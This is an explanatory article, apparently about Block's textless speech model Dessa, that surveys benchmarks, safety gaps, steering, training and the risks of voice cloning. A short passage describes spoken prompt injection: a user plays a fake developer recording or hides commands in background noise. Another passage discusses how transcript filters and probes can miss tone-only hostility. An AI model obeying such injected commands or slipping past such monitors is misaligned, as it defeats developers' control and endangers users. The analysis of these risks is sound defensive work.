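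A textless model can evidently pick up a speaker's manner and continue in it. This is useful for finishing an audiobook passage, but in a conversation the model usually shouldn't answer an angry speaker in an angry voice.

### Tests of tone and stress

*Salmon* (Maimon, Roth and Adi, 2024) introduced the SALMon tests, which check whether a model rates the more natural of two recordings as more probable, so guessing would score 50 per cent. In the consistency test for emotion, one recording keeps the same emotion throughout and the other switches halfway, for example from happy to sad. In the alignment test, a cheerful or sad sentence is spoken in a voice that matches the words in one recording and contradicts them in the other.

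| System | Text in training | Emotion stays consistent | Emotion matches the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharitonov and colleagues | none | 40.5 | 55.5 |
| TWIST, 7 billion weights | warm start | 61.5 | 51.5 |
| Spirit LM, expressive version | warm start, mixed text and speech | 73.5 | 52.0 |
| Transcriber followed by a text model | yes | 53.5 | 50.5 |
| People | – | 97.2 | 93.3 |

Spirit LM's expressive version adds symbols for pitch and style to its speech units, which probably explains its lead on consistency. The model with pitch and duration scored recordings whose emotion changed halfway higher than consistent ones more than half the time, though it got 83 per cent right when the speaker changed instead. No system was much better than guessing at matching tone to words.

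These scores may understate the models' abilities. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) criticises the practice of judging a recording by one overall score. Under the paper's scoring methods, which agree better with human ratings of generated speech, the best model closes 83 per cent of the gap to human performance on SALMon.

*StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) presents a test of spoken stress that is very close to Block's example, and illustrates the problem with the sentence "I didn't say she stole the money". An actor recorded sentences with different words stressed, and models had to choose between two possible meanings. People were right 92.6 per cent of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.5 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model 68.8 per cent. Most open models scored between 49 and 57 per cent, or about chance.

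A cascade scored 83.4 per cent, more than any of these speech models. Its transcriber marked the stressed words, and GPT-4o then worked out the meaning from the text. Ordinary transcripts do lose stress, as Block says, but a developer who knows to look for it can add it to the transcript. A slight crack in the voice is much harder to write down, as is a cue that nobody thought to label. Yosha and colleagues also trained an open speech model on about 17,000 synthetic recordings, and it then scored 86.2 per cent.

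### What the clips show about emotion

Making an emotional sound, recognising how another person feels and responding well are separate abilities. Block says that Dessa "hears and speaks" emotion, but Block's clips are mostly evidence that it speaks emotion.

In a clip about the model's release, Dessa laughs in the middle of a sentence, which shows that it can produce a convincing laugh at a suitable moment. It may have responded to amusement in the other person's voice, but funny words could have prompted the same laugh.

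Dessa also gets louder when someone asks it to speak up. The request is in the words, so the clip doesn't test whether Dessa detects tone, but it is a good example of learning without labels. Block says nobody taught the model to do this. In recorded calls, "sorry, can you speak up?" often comes just before louder speech. A model that predicts the next sound can learn the connection if its representation preserves loudness.

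In the anniversary clip, Dessa reacts to a surprise by gasping "oh my god" under its breath, then giving thanks in a voice that sounds close to tears. This is probably the most impressive vocal performance of the three clips. But a pleasant surprise calls for that reply however the other person sounds, so the clip doesn't show whether Dessa responds to emotion in their voice. The life-advice clip, which Block considers "genuinely empathetic", doesn't show this either, because people who ask for advice normally explain what is wrong.

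A clearer test would compare Dessa's replies when a person says the same words in two tones of voice. None of the clips Block describes includes this comparison, and no researcher with early access appears to have published one. The replies should differ in content as well as sound because, as Chen and colleagues point out in their paper on TASTE2, a distressed user needs different words, not only a gentler voice.

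### Block's safety argument

Block argues that AI is becoming more powerful and independent while remaining "nearly deaf to the emotion in our voices". It asks readers to imagine being in serious pain while a voice AI carries on without detecting it. For instance, an assistant leading an exercise session might read out the next movement while the user gasps. Block presents Dessa as a step towards fixing this.

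The danger is greatest for a cascade that works from plain transcripts, but some cascades do surprisingly well. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a cascade came first in emotion understanding with 3.36 points, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 with 3.34. That cascade may pass information about tone to its text model, or the emotions may have been clear from the words in the test.

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) separated these possibilities for 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model the same questions about an original recording and about a synthetic voice reading its transcript. The difference in accuracy, in percentage points, measures how much the model gained from the original sound.

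| Model | Speaker, emotion and setting | Gain from the sound | Stress and intonation | Gain from the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 open models | 46.7% | 9.8 | 33.5% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 | 75.4% | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 56.7% | 18.3 | 34.0% | 1.8 |
| The same model after extra training | 69.5% | 30.3 | 78.4% | 38.9 |

Gemini clearly uses tone, so a model built on text can do so. The open models use it much less, even though the information reaches them. Peng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal features of two models. In Gemma-4 12B, a probe identified the higher-pitched of two stretches of speech 97.9 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. Extra training on 219 hours of audio, in the layers where such information was fading, made the model use the sound, which produced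 most of the improvement in the table's last row.

A model that can name an emotion may still reply without taking it into account. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes requests whose words are harmless but become worrying when spoken in a certain voice. In one, an angry speaker asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife. In another, someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away immediately. The leading speech models could usually identify these cues when asked directly, and text models responded properly when the cues were written into the transcript. Yet the speech models often answered as usual, even after a reminder that the speaker's voice might matter.

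This is close to the failure Block describes, but it has a different cause. The best existing models can often detect distress but don't consistently act on it. They do miss subtler cues. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) gives examples of leading models overlooking sarcasm or a user's laughter.

Training on real conversation might help, because people's replies depend on how the other person sounds. A model that predicts those replies is trained directly to respond to tone, whereas a text model learns to reply from words alone. This is the best argument for Block's approach. However, recordings of ordinary conversation contain few medical emergencies, and people's usual replies to distress, such as changing the subject or saying "you'll be fine", aren't always good ones. A text model's training data mentions many times that slurred speech and a drooping face call for an ambulance. Dessa was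 trained without text, so it could detect the slurring but fail to respond appropriately.

Text-based models may also be fairly easy to improve. *ParaBridge* (2026) reports that training on about 1,000 examples made Qwen3-Omni respond to safety-relevant vocal cues it had mostly ignored, such as a child's voice or an emotional tone. If that result holds in real conversations, developers can reduce the danger Block describes without giving up text.

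### Giving instructions

Developers usually control a text-based assistant with written instructions given before the conversation. Block says Dessa was not steered this way in the clips. Unsteered conversation makes for entertaining demonstrations, but a business normally wants to decide what its assistant talks about and how it sounds. IT之家 notes that Block's Square already uses voice AI to take orders, and expects that Dessa could help Block offer such products more cheaply. To take orders, though, Dessa would have to follow the current menu and prices.

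NVIDIA's PersonaPlex is a full-duplex model that takes written instructions. One of its prompts gives it the role of Owen Foster, who works at a restaurant that sells a classic shakshuka for $9.50 and a spicy one for $10.25. Before the conversation starts, the system feeds this text into the stream that normally holds the transcript of the model's own speech, while keeping the model's audio silent. It also puts a short voice sample into the model's audio stream so that the model continues in that voice. During this setup, a steady tone replaces the user's audio.

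*PersonaPlex* tested this with seven questions for each of 50 service roles. In one, a customer asks the agent to confirm a social security number that has one wrong digit. GPT-4o gave PersonaPlex's answers an average score of 4.48, compared with 4.73 for Gemini and 1.75 for Moshi, the model PersonaPlex started from. When trained on a quarter of the data, PersonaPlex still scored 4.20.

The voice sample would work just as well in a textless model. The role description would have to be spoken, and at 150 words a minute, a 200-word description would last 80 seconds, about half the length of PersonaPlex's longest training sequences. The model would also have to learn that this speech is an instruction, because in ordinary conversation a natural answer to "you work at a restaurant" is "no, I don't".

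Playing the model a recording of a good waiter and letting it continue in the same way might work better. Kharitonov and colleagues showed that pitch and tempo carry over from a spoken opening, but it is unknown whether politeness or accuracy would too. Block lists in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the conversation, among the questions it wants researchers to study. PersonaPlex may have an advantage here too. It can play roles far from its training, such as an astronaut with a failing reactor, and NVIDIA suspects this ability comes from the text used to train the underlying language model.

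Spoken instructions also reach the model in the same form as everything else people say to it. A user could therefore play a recording that claims to come from the developer, or hide a command in background noise, an attack that Wang and colleagues include in their tests. A separate channel for the developer would reduce this risk.

A script also makes it easy to control delivery precisely. *JoyAI-Talker* (2026) describes a voice model with ten written tags for sounds such as laughs, sighs and coughs. Its developers can put a sigh directly before "I understand" or a laugh after a particular sentence. A textless model has no script to put tags in, so its developers could ask for a sadder voice but would find it hard to choose the exact word on which the voice breaks.

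### Teaching good conduct and checking the results

Assistants normally learn how to behave from written examples of good replies and from preference training. A textless model can learn from audio versions of both. In preference training, people listen to two replies, A and B, and choose the better one. Developers then fit a scoring model r to their choices with a formula such as

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

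If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that 88 per cent of listeners will choose A. Further training then makes replies with high scores more likely.

The main difficulty is producing the examples. Synthetic dialogues like PersonaPlex's would bring text in indirectly, and so would using a text model as the judge, as *Align-SLM* does. To keep its claim that Dessa learned from audio alone, Block would need to have people act out good replies or find such replies in its recordings. Listeners may also prefer a warm voice to good advice, and training would then make the model more charming but not more helpful. Block has not said whether Dessa had any training of this kind. *PersonaPlex* leaves such training to future work, so the gap isn't unique to textless models.

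Checking what Dessa says is also harder. Moshi generates its words as text slightly before the sound, so software can in principle stop a harmful sentence before anyone hears it. Dessa's developers would have to either transcribe its speech after the user has heard it or delay the audio and spoil the timing. A filter that reads the transcript would also miss an insult conveyed only by tone, such as a sarcastic "that was clever".

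Other software could monitor the audio directly for hostility or distress. With access to the model's internal features, researchers could also use linear probes, which don't require the model to produce text. A probe might find, for example, that Dessa's internal features represent pain in a user's voice even when its reply doesn't reflect that pain. But each probe detects only what researchers have thought to label, so probes can miss unexpected problems that someone might notice in a written record.

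### Risks of a humanlike voice

A natural-sounding voice makes deception easier. The FBI advises people to listen for odd tone and word choice when they suspect a cloned voice, but Croucher observes that models like Dessa are built to pass that test. Agreeing on a secret word with family members is more reliable. In 2025, an impostor used an AI imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails. A full-duplex model could make such impersonations possible in live conversation.

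Automation also changes whom scammers have time to target. Croucher cites a 2012 paper in which Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that absurd scam emails save the sender time because only the most gullible people reply. If a machine can hold any number of conversations, scammers no longer need this filter and can pursue more sceptical people too.

Block has not shown Dessa imitating a particular person, but the model may well be able to, since models that continue speech tend to keep the voice they are given, as AudioLM did from three seconds of sound. Dessa might be poorly suited to scams because it doesn't take written instructions, and a scam caller has to stick to a story. But a model that runs on a laptop is hard to control once people have copies, and its maker can't monitor the calls. The original Dessa startup faced a similar decision in 2019, when it withheld its Joe Rogan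 voice model and warned that such technology could be used to impersonate a politician and sway an election.

People may also become attached to such a voice. In March 2025, *Sesame's AI voice is so real, it's unsettling* (Gülen, 2025) reported that users of a voice model from the company Sesame described long, almost emotional conversations. That model also hesitated, chuckled and made breathing sounds. These reports are anecdotal. Croucher thinks a convincing voice could comfort lonely people. But a model that sounds tearful with gratitude gives users a reason to feel that somebody would miss them, and a company could exploit that feeling to keep them talking.

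Dessa's voices can also suggest a speaker's social group, as in the clip of the tired produce worker with an African American way of speaking. Caffier hints that the replies to that post were unpleasant. A company that used such a voice in a product could spread a caricature of real people, even if nobody at the company had chosen the accent or the job.

The same associations could affect how a model treats its users. Wang and colleagues gave speech models identical scripts in voices that differed in gender, age or accent, and found that the models were less fair when the voice conveyed these differences than when the text stated them. Dessa learned from people who presumably respond to accents, so it could have picked up their prejudices along with their timing. Researchers with access to it could test for this by having speakers with different accents ask for the same advice about a job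 or a loan.
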